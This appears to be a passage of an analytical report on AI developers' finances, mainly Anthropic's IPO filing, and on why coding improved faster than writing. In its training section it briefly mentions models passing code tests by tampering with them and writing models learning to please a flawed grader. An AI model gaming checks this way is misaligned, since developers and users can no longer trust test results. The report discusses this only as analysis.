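Anthropic attributes the third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion spent on computing under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Its adjusted margin, which excludes charitable charges and the shares it gives to staff, was 19% in the second quarter and 15% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Paying staff in shares uses no cash but leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company, so they have reason to look at the unadjusted margin as well.

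The net loss is far larger but is a much less useful measure of the business. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts it at $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, of which $94 billion was an accounting adjustment. Anthropic had borrowed from investors through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares, and its reported losses grew because investors valued the company more highly. For example, if an investor lends $1 billion through a note that converts into a fixed number of shares, and the shares then triple in value, the note is worth about $3 billion. The company records a $2 billion loss, although no money has left its bank account.

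Cash flow is a better measure of how urgently the company needs money. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion more than they used, partly because of when customers paid and when bills fell due. After the company spent $482 million on equipment and other lasting assets, about $3.45 billion remained (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). A company in this position doesn't need to squeeze its users to get through the next few months, but that conclusion doesn't extend to its long-term contracts.

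### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Estimates of Anthropic's computing commitments rose quickly during the autumn. In late September, PYMNTS reported $518 billion (*Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition*, 2026). The October filing left the total blank (Rijo, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, 2026), and Mowshowitz estimated it at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's November amendment put it at $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The totals differ partly because they include different contracts. Tully counted $630 billion in seven contracts, 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel.

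AP reports that $70 billion of the $895.4 billion Anthropic has promised to spend falls due within twelve months. That is slightly more than the $68 billion in revenue that four quarters like the third would bring in. In the second quarter, Anthropic took in $2.08 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing. To keep that ratio while spending $70 billion on computing, it would need about $146 billion in revenue a year, more than double the third-quarter pace.

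Customers have promised Anthropic much less. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that at the end of June, signed contracts guaranteed Anthropic about $10.8 billion in future revenue. Many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, so Anthropic writes in the filing, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". It has been offering companies lower token prices for multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

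Shareholders, unlike suppliers, have no right to get their money back. Anthropic and some existing holders offered 980 million shares at $83 each. Anthropic itself sold about 956 million of these, raising about $79 billion before fees, enough to cover a little over a year of the commitments now falling due. It also gave the banks an option on another 147 million shares (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that the price was above the expected range of $70 to $78 and valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

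At the third-quarter pace, Anthropic's adjusted profit comes to about $10 billion a year, less than 1% of that valuation. If investors eventually wanted annual profits of 5% of that valuation, the company would have to earn $75 billion a year. At a 30% profit margin, that would require $250 billion in annual sales, nearly four times the third-quarter pace. Even if every shareholder were content to wait for those profits, Anthropic would still be under pressure to find customers who pay a lot, because its suppliers' bills are due on fixed dates.

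### Which customers bring in the money

Anthropic's accounts divide revenue into two lines. In the first half of 2026, usage-based sales brought in $13.06 billion and subscriptions $3.22 billion, according to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, an article by the Chinese technology publication 极客公园 (GeekPark). Subscriptions include company plans as well as personal ones, so individuals who pay for Claude themselves account for less than a fifth of revenue, perhaps much less. Anthropic earns nothing from advertising, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no plan to sell any.

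Neither line separates coding from other work. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts Claude Code's annual recurring revenue at $2.5 billion and rising. That figure excludes revenue from programming tools that other companies build on Anthropic's API, so it doesn't cover all of Anthropic's coding revenue.

Large organisations dominate the usage-based sales. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, up from about 950 a year earlier. About 250 had brought in $10 million or more. The five largest accounted for roughly a quarter of revenue over nine months, and none for more than a tenth. Sacra reports that the other customers generated 79% of revenue in the third quarter, so dependence on the top five seems to be falling. VentureBeat's *Anthropic revenue tied to two customers as AI pricing war threatens margins*, which covered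 an earlier period, described a company that could be badly hurt by losing just two customers. No single buyer can now decide what Anthropic builds, though buyers with similar needs can still influence those decisions collectively.

Anthropic also reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year ago now spend about nine times as much as they did then. It excludes personal subscribers from this measure because they pay fixed prices. 极客公园 reads this exclusion and the lack of a user count in the filing as a sign that Anthropic doesn't care much about individuals. That reading is harsh, because a company that sells mainly to businesses would naturally report business measures to investors, and spending on a fixed-price subscription doesn't rise with use.

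In the third quarter of 2026, Claude Enterprise users who didn't use Claude Code spent an average of under $75 a month. The top 5% of those who did use it spent about 20 times that, or up to $1,500. Some reports of the filing say that Claude Code's heaviest enterprise customers spend 20 times as much as others, but the figures compare individual users, not companies. Comparing the heaviest coders with the average non-coder also exaggerates the general gap between the two groups, and Anthropic's figure doesn't show what a typical coder spends.

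It does help explain how revenue can steer a company.

| Person | Revenue per month | Number needed to match one heavy coding user |
|---|---|---|
| Free user, no advertisements | $0 | No number is enough |
| Subscriber on a $20 plan | $20 | 75 |
| Office user without Claude Code | Under $75 | 20 |
| Heavy Claude Code user | Up to $1,500 | 1 |

Suppose a new model is useful enough that each of these people gives it 10% more work. The heavy coding user's bill rises by up to $150 a month. The subscriber still pays $20 and the free user still pays nothing, but both cost more to serve. An improvement that lets agents take on longer programming tasks therefore raises revenue automatically, whereas better help with letters raises it only if more people subscribe or fewer cancel. A fixed subscription does benefit users in one way, because the company gains nothing from keeping a subscriber talking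 for longer than necessary.

Free users may still be worth something to Anthropic. It books the cost of their computing under sales and marketing, and its filing explains that developers and other professionals often start using Claude and later persuade their employers to buy it. If one free user in a thousand leads to one heavy coding user at $1,500 a month, each free user is worth an average of $1.50 a month. That gives the company a reason to look after free users, especially programmers. Anthropic warns investors that a rival with a stronger consumer app could win over these professionals first.

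The company is also trying to earn more from people who don't write code. It released Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, in January 2026, and reports that people adopted it faster than they had Claude Code at the same stage (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). If office agents come to use as much computing as coding agents do, the gap in the table should shrink, and improvements in research, planning or writing would earn the company more than they do now.

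### How Anthropic spends its computing

Franzen puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion. Kahn reports $9.7 billion for research computing alone, which can't be right if Franzen's total for all computing is correct. The $9.7 billion is more likely the whole research and development budget, including salaries. Total operating costs were $17 billion, so after subtracting that budget, $2.4 billion for serving paying customers and $3.8 billion for sales and marketing, about $1 billion is left for administration, which is plausible.

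These figures also allow a rough estimate of what free users cost. The $3.8 billion sales and marketing budget covers partners' fees, advertising, staff and computing for free access. Franzen gives $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships, excluding staff and computing. If the budget includes all of that spending, at most about $640 million remains for sales staff and free users' computing. In that case, free access took at most 7% of Anthropic's computing. Subtracting the cost of serving paying customers as well leaves at least $5.9 billion, or about two thirds of computing spending, which probably went to research.

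Once a model exists, serving customers is very profitable, with $2.4 billion of costs against $16.3 billion of revenue. Most of the computing goes towards later models. Those models may benefit their users, but the letter writer who reaches a usage limit today is competing for chips with researchers as well as with the software firm's agents.

On these numbers, Anthropic could have afforded to double free access. That would have cost at most $640 million over six months, and the company had $3.45 billion of cash left over. The obstacle in that period may have been a shortage of chips, because Anthropic writes that customers wanted more computing than it had. In the third quarter it paid extra to get more at short notice, which reduced its margin. This is some evidence that it will give up profit to meet demand, although nobody outside the company can tell how much of the extra capacity went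 to users and how much to research.

### Prices, limits and cheaper models

When computing is scarce, a free answer costs the company whatever it could have earned by using the same chips for something else. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a price of $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.1, so a free answer of 1,000 tokens takes up capacity that could have brought in five cents. Producing the answer may cost Anthropic only one cent, but if a paying customer is waiting for the chips, the company also loses the four cents it would have made by serving that customer.

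Developers have three main ways to share out the capacity. They can raise API prices, which leaves it to the customers who will pay most. They can also limit usage on fixed plans. A $20 subscriber who generates two million output tokens a month would pay $100 for them through the API, plus the charge for input, so a company short of chips has good reason to restrict that subscriber first. Anthropic discloses that it has changed usage limits, and sometimes what its models and products can do, and may do so again. Some of these changes have led to accusations that it didn't explain them properly.

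A developer can also route requests to a smaller model. If a large model costs ten cents an answer and a small one costs one cent, sending 70% of requests to the small model cuts the average cost from ten cents to 3.7. Users lose nothing when the small model does the job as well, and they often get a faster answer. But the company saves nine cents on every request it routes this way, even when the small model gives a worse answer, and a user who can't see which model answered may conclude that AI is bad at the task. An API customer who specifies a model and tests it is much better protected.

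Usage limits may still serve users as a group if they keep the service available at busy times. 极客公园 infers from the size of coding customers' bills that Anthropic must favour these customers over individual subscribers. Anthropic has a clear incentive to do this, but it doesn't disclose how it divides computing capacity among customers, so the inference is unproven.

### OpenAI's accounts and its free users

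OpenAI's finances are harder to check. A headline in DoNews' *Anthropic报告：Claude Code用户编程智能体使用率翻倍* (2026) gives its 2025 revenue as $13.1 billion and its loss as $38.5 billion. Other published figures put its costs at about $34 billion and its net loss at $60.4 billion. With those revenue and cost figures, the operating loss would be around $21 billion. Both net losses must therefore include large charges from outside the day-to-day business, roughly $18 billion and $39 billion respectively. Revalued securities could explain such charges, as they did at Anthropic, but the totals don't show which charges each figure includes. The $21 billion operating loss is the more useful number for judging how much OpenAI needs from its customers.

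OpenAI has also not published a breakdown of its 2026 revenue comparable to Anthropic's two lines. A filing for a public listing would probably include one, but Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* in late October that the listing was now expected in 2027.

OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom about 100 million pay and 1.1 billion do not. If advertising brought in one dollar a month from each free user, it would earn $13.2 billion a year, about as much as the whole company's revenue in 2025. A small change in how long free users stay, or how often they look for something to buy, could therefore matter a great deal to OpenAI. It would not affect Anthropic's revenue, because Anthropic sells no advertisements. This gives OpenAI more reason than Anthropic to make a free product that is good, and also one that holds people's attention.

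Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, and Microsoft from software and cloud computing. The profits let them give a model away or sell it below cost for years if it protects those businesses, and users gain from the low prices. But the model then has to serve the older business too. An assistant that makes people search less could be good for users and bad for a company that sells search advertisements. Because these companies don't need their models to make a profit separately, it is also harder to tell from their accounts which users the models are meant to please.

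### Suppliers that own shares

Anthropic has promised much of its computing spending to its own shareholders. Kahn counts at least $389.9 billion in commitments to Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. Google's share rose from $114.5 billion in the October filing to $121.3 billion a week later. Anthropic also made 48% of its first-half sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023.

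When a cloud company owns shares in an AI developer, its profit from selling computing to the developer can outweigh its loss as a shareholder. For example, a cloud company might own 14% of a developer and make 30 cents of profit on each dollar of computing it sells. If the developer buys $1 billion of capacity from that company and the capacity turns out to be useless, the company's shares lose about $140 million in value, but it makes $300 million in profit on the sale. An investor with no cloud business has no such profit to offset its loss.

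This could lead suppliers to prefer models that need more computing to do the same job, which would be bad for anyone paying by the token. There is little sign that any such preference has prevailed. Anthropic states that its Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. But even without votes, suppliers can influence the company through the price and supply of chips, and Anthropic reports that cloud providers have sometimes refused to sell it as much capacity as it wanted.

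### Buyers who resist the bill

If the customers who spend the most steer AI companies, it matters whether they get value for their money. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026), by an investor in software companies, uses records from Ramp, which tracks payments at more than 85,000 US businesses. The top 1% of firms spent $9,568 per employee in September, compared with $15.70 at the median firm, and accounted for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. But they spent 3% less in September than in July, after a sharp drop in August. Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, less than the $6.8 billion it added in the second.

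Start-ups and technology firms make up a larger share of Ramp's customers than of American businesses in general, and the top 1% is a small group whose spending varies a lot over time. Some of these firms probably build products on AI models, so their spending per employee includes work done for their own customers. The figures are good evidence that demand is very concentrated, but weaker evidence of whether a typical large company is cutting back.

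Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, attributes the slowdown mainly to falling prices. Anthropic reports that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is less than half of the $1.4 billion by which its growth slowed, though newer models also do tasks for less money, which may explain more of the slowdown. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had also become less attractive compared with its rivals'. He writes that customers disliked several versions of Opus, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Ramp's figures partly fit this explanation. In September the share of firms paying OpenAI rose by 1.1 percentage points, and the share paying Anthropic rose by only a quarter of a point.

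Under any of these explanations, buyers have some power because they can use less, demand lower prices or switch. Anthropic's cheaper tasks are what one would expect from a company that takes this power seriously. This supports the view that AI companies profit when their products are useful, at least to customers who track their spending closely.

### Coding revenue and the reasons for coding skill

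The best-known estimates of the coding market come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic and benefits when others believe such numbers. Menlo surveyed 495 US business decision-makers in November 2025 and, according to AllMind, found that Anthropic had 40% of companies' spending on language models and 54% of their spending on coding. Menlo also decided whom to ask and how to weight the answers. PitchBook's report repeats the 54% figure, probably from the same survey, so it isn't separate evidence. Ramp's payment records are more independent. They show that Anthropic had 60.5% of spending on AI tokens in one week of October 2026, but this covers all uses, not just coding.

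Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, reports that two companies now share 70% of the market for business coding. Whatever the exact shares, programming clearly brings in a lot of money. According to 极客公园, Anthropic writes in its filing that it organises its research priorities, product plans and marketing around business use. This is the accounts' most direct link between who pays and which skills a developer works on, but Anthropic was addressing prospective shareholders, who would want to hear it.

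Even so, it doesn't follow that Anthropic improved coding because coders pay. Mowshowitz thinks the company's main plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A developer with that plan would want models that program well even if no customer paid for them. Programming is also easier to train than tact because a computer can check the results. The accounts don't divide the $9.7 billion research budget between coding, writing and other work, and they could look the same whether Anthropic improved coding for the revenue, for its own research or because it was the easiest skill to train.

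## Writing and coding: what people use AI for and which skill improved

Records of what people ask models to do and which skills have improved give some idea of whether developers prioritize coding for its revenue or because it is easy to train.

### What people ask chatbots to do

The best-known study of ChatGPT's users is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI and outside economists. The team took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. A language model sorted each message into one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context, so no researcher read the users' chats. To test the labels, the team compared the model's choices with people's on a public set of conversations.

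Writing fell from 36% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024 to 24% a year later. Computer programming made up only 4.2% of messages over the whole period. At work, writing was the most common use by far, at about 40% of messages. In around two thirds of writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise rework text they had supplied.

Messages about writing still increased over that year, from roughly 160 million a day to 630 million, because total daily messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans rose from 451 million to 2.6 billion. Other uses grew faster, above all looking up information.

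The sample probably understates coding. It leaves out company plans, people who weren't logged in, and anyone who had refused to let OpenAI train on their messages. It also leaves out the API and Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. Technical help, which includes programming, fell from 12% of messages to about 5%, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have moved to those other products.

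Newer figures for the consumer app are similar. Practical guidance, writing and information-seeking were still the leading uses in OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), published in August. Rijo puts writing at 21.4%, only slightly below the 24% of mid-2025. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, also omits Codex and company accounts. OpenAI says this probably makes business and technical use look smaller than it is. The economist David Deming, a co-author of the 2025 study, has compared it with Anthropic's and Google's research. He puts coding at under 5% of ChatGPT messages and finds that people use the three companies' chatbots in almost the same way. He thinks the difference between chatbots and agents matters more than the difference between companies.

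*Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues at Google, 2026) analyses 14.65 million interactions with Gemini from two weeks in April 2026. More than 86% of the conversational interactions were unrelated to work. The classified interactions exclude paid use of Gemini's API and Google's own coding agent, so the data leave out many of the highest-paying users.

Claude's users do much more programming. Anthropic's Economic Index matches conversations to a US government list of the tasks that make up each occupation. In November 2025, computing and mathematical tasks, which are mostly coding, made up 34% of conversations in the Claude app and 46% of API records, according to the January edition (Anthropic, 2026). Correcting software errors alone accounted for 6% of the conversations and a tenth of the API records. The share in the app had peaked at 40% in March 2025. It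 was 35% in February 2026, according to the March edition, which also describes coding moving from the app to the API (Anthropic, 2026).

For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) began to classify what Claude produced in each conversation. In the app and Claude Cowork, about a third of conversations produced written deliverables such as reports and presentations, another third produced explanations and advice, and about a sixth produced code and technical work. The coding share is about half of February's because the method changed. If a programmer asks why a function fails, the February method counts the conversation as computing, while the June method counts it as an explanation. The June figures also leave out Claude Code. Even so, people using Claude's general-purpose products get a document about twice as often as they get code.

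People's requests also depend on what the model can already do. Multimedia requests rose from 2% to just over 7% of ChatGPT messages in the year to July 2025, with a spike after OpenAI released a better image generator. Earlier usage data could not have shown that demand. Usage figures therefore reflect what people find worth doing with the current model, but are a poor guide to what they would do with one that wrote much better.

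### Why messages, tokens and revenue differ

Coding looks like a minor use of AI when researchers count messages, and like the main use when they count text. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied Codex and ChatGPT together. In the 28 days to 11 June 2026, fewer than 1% of active individual users used Codex, but it produced 16.5% of the tokens individuals received from the two products. On those figures, each Codex user got at least 20 times as much text from Codex as the average individual got from ChatGPT. In organisations outside OpenAI, 17.3% of users used Codex, and it produced 63.3% of the tokens. Each of them got about ten times as much text from Codex as the average user there got from ChatGPT.

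Some people use Codex to draft documents or analyse data, so its share of tokens overstates coding's share. But the study found that software work was every group's largest use of it.

A hypothetical day of use shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose 95 people each redraft one letter and five people each give an agent one coding job. A letter takes one call to the model and 500 tokens. A coding job takes 50 calls and 100,000 tokens, and the developer charges $50 per million tokens. One in twelve letter writers has a $20 monthly subscription, which is about 67 cents a day.

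| What one counts | Letters | Coding jobs | Coding's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, or requests they typed | 95 | 5 | 5% |
| Calls to the model | 95 | 250 | 72% |
| Tokens produced | 47,500 | 500,000 | 91% |
| Revenue | about $5 | $25 | 82% |

All four percentages describe the same hundred people. Anthropic's API figures depend on the number of calls, because Claude Code breaks a job into many small calls and the Economic Index labels each one as a separate task. Coding's 46% is therefore a share of records, and its share of the jobs people handed over may be quite different.

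Real conversations differ in the same direction. According to Anthropic's June edition, work conversations in Claude's app and Cowork that build an app use more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many. Building an app therefore takes at least 15 times as many tokens as an explanation. OpenAI reports that the tenth of firms that use its products most produce 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as typical firms, so total tokens mainly reflect the habits of heavy users.

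Counts of people or messages are better for finding out what most users want help with, while token counts and customers' bills are better for predicting what a company will work on next. Message counts, token counts and revenue don't measure how much people benefit.

Paying customers also use AI to write prose. Documents and reports are the most common output of work conversations with Claude, at 20%. About 80% of the conversations that produce marketing copy are for work, while more than 80% of the conversations that produce creative writing are personal. If developers set their priorities by revenue, one would expect them to put much more effort into improving business documents than stories or private letters.

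### GPT-5.2's writing

OpenAI has admitted that it made GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, worse at writing while it concentrated on other skills. Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declared an internal "code red" after Google's Gemini 3 won good reviews. He told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT and to put off other projects, including advertising.

At a town hall for software developers in January 2026, someone asked Altman about complaints that GPT-5.2's prose was unwieldy. "I think we just screwed that up," he answered, as quoted in Futurism's *Regression to Mean*. He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering. According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, he presented this as a trade-off over limited resources rather than a lasting change of direction. He hoped later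 versions of GPT-5 would write much better than GPT-4.5, a model from February 2025.

Altman's admission is credible because he had little to gain from saying that a product on sale was worse than an older one. If GPT-4.5 wrote better than GPT-5.2, OpenAI already knew how to build a model that wrote better, so ignorance can't fully explain the decline, and the company chose to put coding first.

He didn't say that OpenAI did so for money. An audience of developers would have been pleased to hear that coding came first, whatever the real reason, and better coding also helps OpenAI's own staff. The code red didn't clearly push towards coding either. It was meant to improve the product that ordinary people use, and OpenAI must have started work on GPT-5.2 well before then. Competition may have mattered more through time pressure, because a company in a hurry has less time to notice that a model's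 writing has become clumsy and to fix it.

OpenAI has released several models since, including GPT-5.6 and Astra. Usage data can't establish whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise with them, because writing's share of messages began to fall long before GPT-5.2 came out and also depends on how quickly other uses grow. A sound test would be to have GPT-4.5, GPT-5.2 and the latest model each draft people's own letters and reports, then show those people the unlabelled drafts and ask which they would send. Companies can run such tests cheaply, but they have less reason to publish the results than to publish coding scores, which their highest-paying customers ask about.

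### Tests of coding and tests of writing

Progress in coding is much easier to document. SWE-bench, one of the best-known tests, gives a model a real problem report from an open-source software project. The model edits the code, and the project's own tests check whether the problem is fixed. In 2023, the best model solved about 2% of the problems. By the end of 2025, leading models solved about 80% of a smaller set that people had screened for fairness. The sets differ, and models may have memorized some of the answers in training because the projects are public, but a rise this large is hard to explain without a large gain in skill.

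Users have also begun to delegate longer jobs. Johnston and colleagues estimated how long each Codex request would take an experienced person. During the first half of 2026, the share of individual Codex users who had delegated at least one job estimated at more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. This measures attempts, some of which will have failed, but people seldom keep giving day-long jobs to an agent that can't do them.

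Writing has no equivalent of a software project's test suite. Researchers can show people two answers without naming the models and ask which is better, as the public website Chatbot Arena does. But visitors who vote in seconds may reward answers that look thorough, and the score covers recipes and arithmetic as well as prose. Other tests use a language model to mark stories, which is cheap and repeatable, but the marking model may have the same flaws as the model that wrote them. Rising scores on these tests are therefore weaker evidence of better writing than rising SWE-bench scores are of better programming.

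When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2, one of the main results came from GDPval, a test that OpenAI built from tasks in many occupations. Experts compared the model's documents, spreadsheets and other work with a professional's, and rated the model's work at least as good about 71% of the time. Less than seven weeks later, Altman conceded that the model's writing had suffered. Both can be true, because an expert who marks a budget or a care plan looks mainly for correct and complete content, and will often accept prose that someone writing a letter wouldn't send.

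*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares what researchers test AI agents on with what people do for a living. The researchers collected 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks and drew a sample of 10,288 that covered a similar range of work. They used a language model to match each task to the US government's list of occupations and skills. People checked 90 of the matches and agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

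Computing and mathematical work dominated the benchmarks, although only 7.6% of American workers do it. Comparing it with other desk jobs is more informative than comparing it with all jobs, because nobody would expect a software agent to be tested on manual work.

| Field | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
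| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues also added up wages in each field and found that management was among the most valuable fields, but benchmark makers had largely ignored it. They conclude that researchers choose fields less for their economic value than for "methodological convenience", meaning that tasks are easy to state and results are easy to check.

University researchers built many of these coding benchmarks, even though they earn nothing when software firms spend more on AI. This is good evidence that revenue alone doesn't explain the attention to code. GDPval covered the widest range of occupations and skills of any test in the collection, though it has only 220 tasks. It comes from a company with products to sell in all those fields, so here commercial interest seems to have widened the range of work that researchers test.

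The study has limits as evidence about letters. It included only tests in which an agent acts step by step in a setting such as a web browser or a computer desktop. That rule favours computing and excludes most tests of prose, where the model writes an answer. The researchers inferred benchmark makers' motive from the pattern rather than asking them why they chose their tasks. Companies also have private tests, so a developer could be measuring the quality of its models' letters without outsiders knowing.

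### Training with checkable rewards

Ease of checking matters even more in training than in testing. Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training that relies on graded answers. Chatterji and colleagues distinguish rewards given by another model that has learned to grade answers from checkable rewards, which are given by a function that compares answers with the known correct result.

Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at writing a function that converts dates from one format to another. The developer first writes a set of tests, such as whether "3 May 2026" comes out as "2026-05-03". The model then makes eight attempts, with some randomness so that they differ. A computer runs each one and gives it a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. Finally, the training program changes the model's parameters in proportion to

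Σ (rᵢ − r̄) · ∇ log π(yᵢ | x).

Here x is the task, yᵢ is attempt number i, rᵢ is its reward, and r̄ is the average reward across the eight attempts. π(yᵢ | x) is the probability the model gives that attempt, and ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the change in parameters that would raise that probability fastest. If two attempts pass, the average is 0.25. The two successes get a weight of +0.75 and become more likely, while the six failures get −0.25 and become less likely. The developer repeats this over many tasks. No one has to show the model a correct solution, so it can find methods the developer didn't know.

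If all eight attempts pass, or all fail, each attempt gets a weight of zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries has only an 8% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, but a 47% chance in 64. More computing power therefore lets a developer train on harder problems, as long as checking an answer takes almost no effort. Code suits this method very well because public projects already contain huge numbers of tests, which a computer can run day and night.

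Now suppose the developer wants the model to write better letters to landlords. A person has to read the drafts and say which is better. If each comparison takes three minutes and the reader earns $20 an hour, a million comparisons cost $1 million, while a million automatic tests at a tenth of a cent each cost $1,000.

Readers' judgments are also noisy, whereas a program's test gives the same result every time. If 60% of people prefer the first of two drafts, a single reader picks the less popular one 40% of the time. It takes about 65 readers to identify the more popular draft with 95% confidence.

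Developers reduce the expense by training a grading model on a limited number of human choices and using it to score everything else. The writing model then learns to produce whatever scores well, even where the scores are wrong. If readers in the sample slightly preferred longer letters, the grader may overrate length, and training will produce letters that are far too long. Developers can correct this only by collecting more human judgements.

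Differences in taste cause another problem, which better graders can't fix. Suppose 60% of users like a plain, firm letter and 40% like a warm one. A model that always writes the plain letter gets the highest average score possible with a single style, but 40% of users get a letter they don't want. Training on average approval will therefore tend to make prose more uniform, even if every reader judges honestly. A model that asked users what they like, or learned it from their earlier letters, could serve both groups, but the developer would have to reward it for pleasing each user rather than the average user.

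Code and prose both have some qualities that are easy to check automatically and some that aren't. Code can pass its tests and still be hard to read or maintain, and a model can sometimes pass by tampering with the tests. With a letter, a computer can verify that a redraft is under 200 words and keeps the date, the rent and the list of repairs. Since most writing requests start from text that the user supplies, developers could use such checks to train models in much of everyday editing, but not in tone, tact or the sense to leave out a threat.

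### Other reasons to put coding first

Better coding models may benefit people who don't consider themselves programmers. OpenAI found that engineering or coding made up over a quarter of the work that staff in business roles did with Codex. Someone in marketing can now have an agent write a small program to clean up a customer list, a job that once needed a colleague from another department. Agents also use code to produce charts and reports, so a better coding model helps even people who never see the code.

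This doesn't help much with writing letters. If programming skill carried over strongly into prose, a model that OpenAI had trained mainly for reasoning and coding should have written better than its predecessors, but Altman said GPT-5.2 wrote worse. One release can't settle how large the spillover from coding to writing is, because a company might get the balance wrong once and right the next time, though it is direct evidence against assuming that the spillover is large. In the earlier worked example, better coding matched the value of better writing only if the spillover was large, and a negative spillover would widen the gap.

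AI developers also want coding models for themselves. In the four weeks to 11 June 2026, Codex produced 99.8% of the tokens that OpenAI staff received from Codex and ChatGPT combined. The median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens that month as in November 2025. Staff use brings in no revenue and OpenAI doesn't limit it, so the company evidently expects it to speed up research. Anthropic has a similar aim if Mowshowitz is right about its strategy.

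Investors might welcome this use of coding models as much as coding revenue, since faster research should lead to more valuable models. Users' gains are less certain. Someone who uses AI to write letters gains little if researchers use the extra speed to build an even better coding model instead of improving prose.

OpenAI's legal staff also adopted the new tools. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Legal work is hard to check automatically, so the increase suggests that models are becoming useful outside software, but it doesn't measure the quality of the work. These employees also have unlimited free use and colleagues who built the product, so they are a poor guide to how quickly an ordinary law firm would adopt the tools.

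### Separating revenue from ease of training

An AI skill might improve because it brings in revenue or because it is easy to train. Both explanations predict more improvement in coding, which brings in a lot of revenue and is easy to check, than in writing personal letters, which brings in little and is hard to check. Testing which explanation is right requires skills for which they predict different results.

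| Skill | What customers pay | Automatic checking | Prediction if revenue decides | Prediction if ease decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business software | Much | Mostly possible | Fast progress | Fast progress |
| Legal and management work | Potentially much | Seldom possible | Fast progress | Slow progress |
| Competition mathematics | Little | Often possible | Slow progress | Fast progress |
| Personal letters and fiction | Little | Seldom possible | Slow progress | Slow progress |

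Competition mathematics is evidence that ease of training, more than revenue, determines which skills improve. In the AIME, an American school contest, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a computer can mark it instantly. Hardly anyone pays for solutions, yet by the end of 2025 leading models could solve nearly every problem in it. Revenue could still be the main cause if developers train on mathematics to teach general reasoning, which they can sell, or to impress investors with a score. That is plausible, but if any skill can count as indirectly profitable, the revenue explanation no longer rules anything out.

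Legal and management work would be the best test in the other direction. Wang and colleagues found few benchmarks for this work, as we would expect if ease of checking determines which skills improve. But models can improve without public tests to show it, and law firms and managers may have been slow to buy for other reasons, such as confidentiality. A better study would have experts grade models from successive years on the same legal tasks, without knowing which model wrote each answer, and compare the gains with those in programming. If law improved almost as fast as code, revenue would have to be a large part of the explanation.

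Money can also make a skill easier to train. A company that expects to sell to law firms can pay lawyers to write model answers and marking schemes, then train a grading model on them. Some skills therefore lack an automatic check partly because no one has been willing to spend enough on one. This weakens the defence that prose lags only because it is hard to measure. Hiring several thousand careful readers would cost far more than running software tests, but at a dollar a comparison, a company that raises tens of billions could easily afford it. Ease of training probably explains why coding improved first and fastest, but expected revenue better explains which of the harder skills developers then pay to train.

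Changes over time could make it easier to tell the commercial explanation from the technical one. OpenAI now sells advertisements to reach free users, many of whom come for help with writing. If its models' prose improves as that income grows, and the prose of models from Anthropic, which has no advertising, doesn't, revenue would be the likelier cause. If someone invents a cheap and reliable way to grade prose, and every developer's models soon write better whoever their customers are, the obstacle was mostly technical.

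## Experiments on models trained for approval, sales or advertising

AI companies change many things between one model and the next, so outsiders can rarely isolate the effect of commercial pressure. Researchers can isolate it by giving a model a commercial goal and comparing it with a copy without one. They have tested goals such as winning users' approval, selling products and promoting sponsors, and measured the effects on real or simulated people.

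### Training on users' approval

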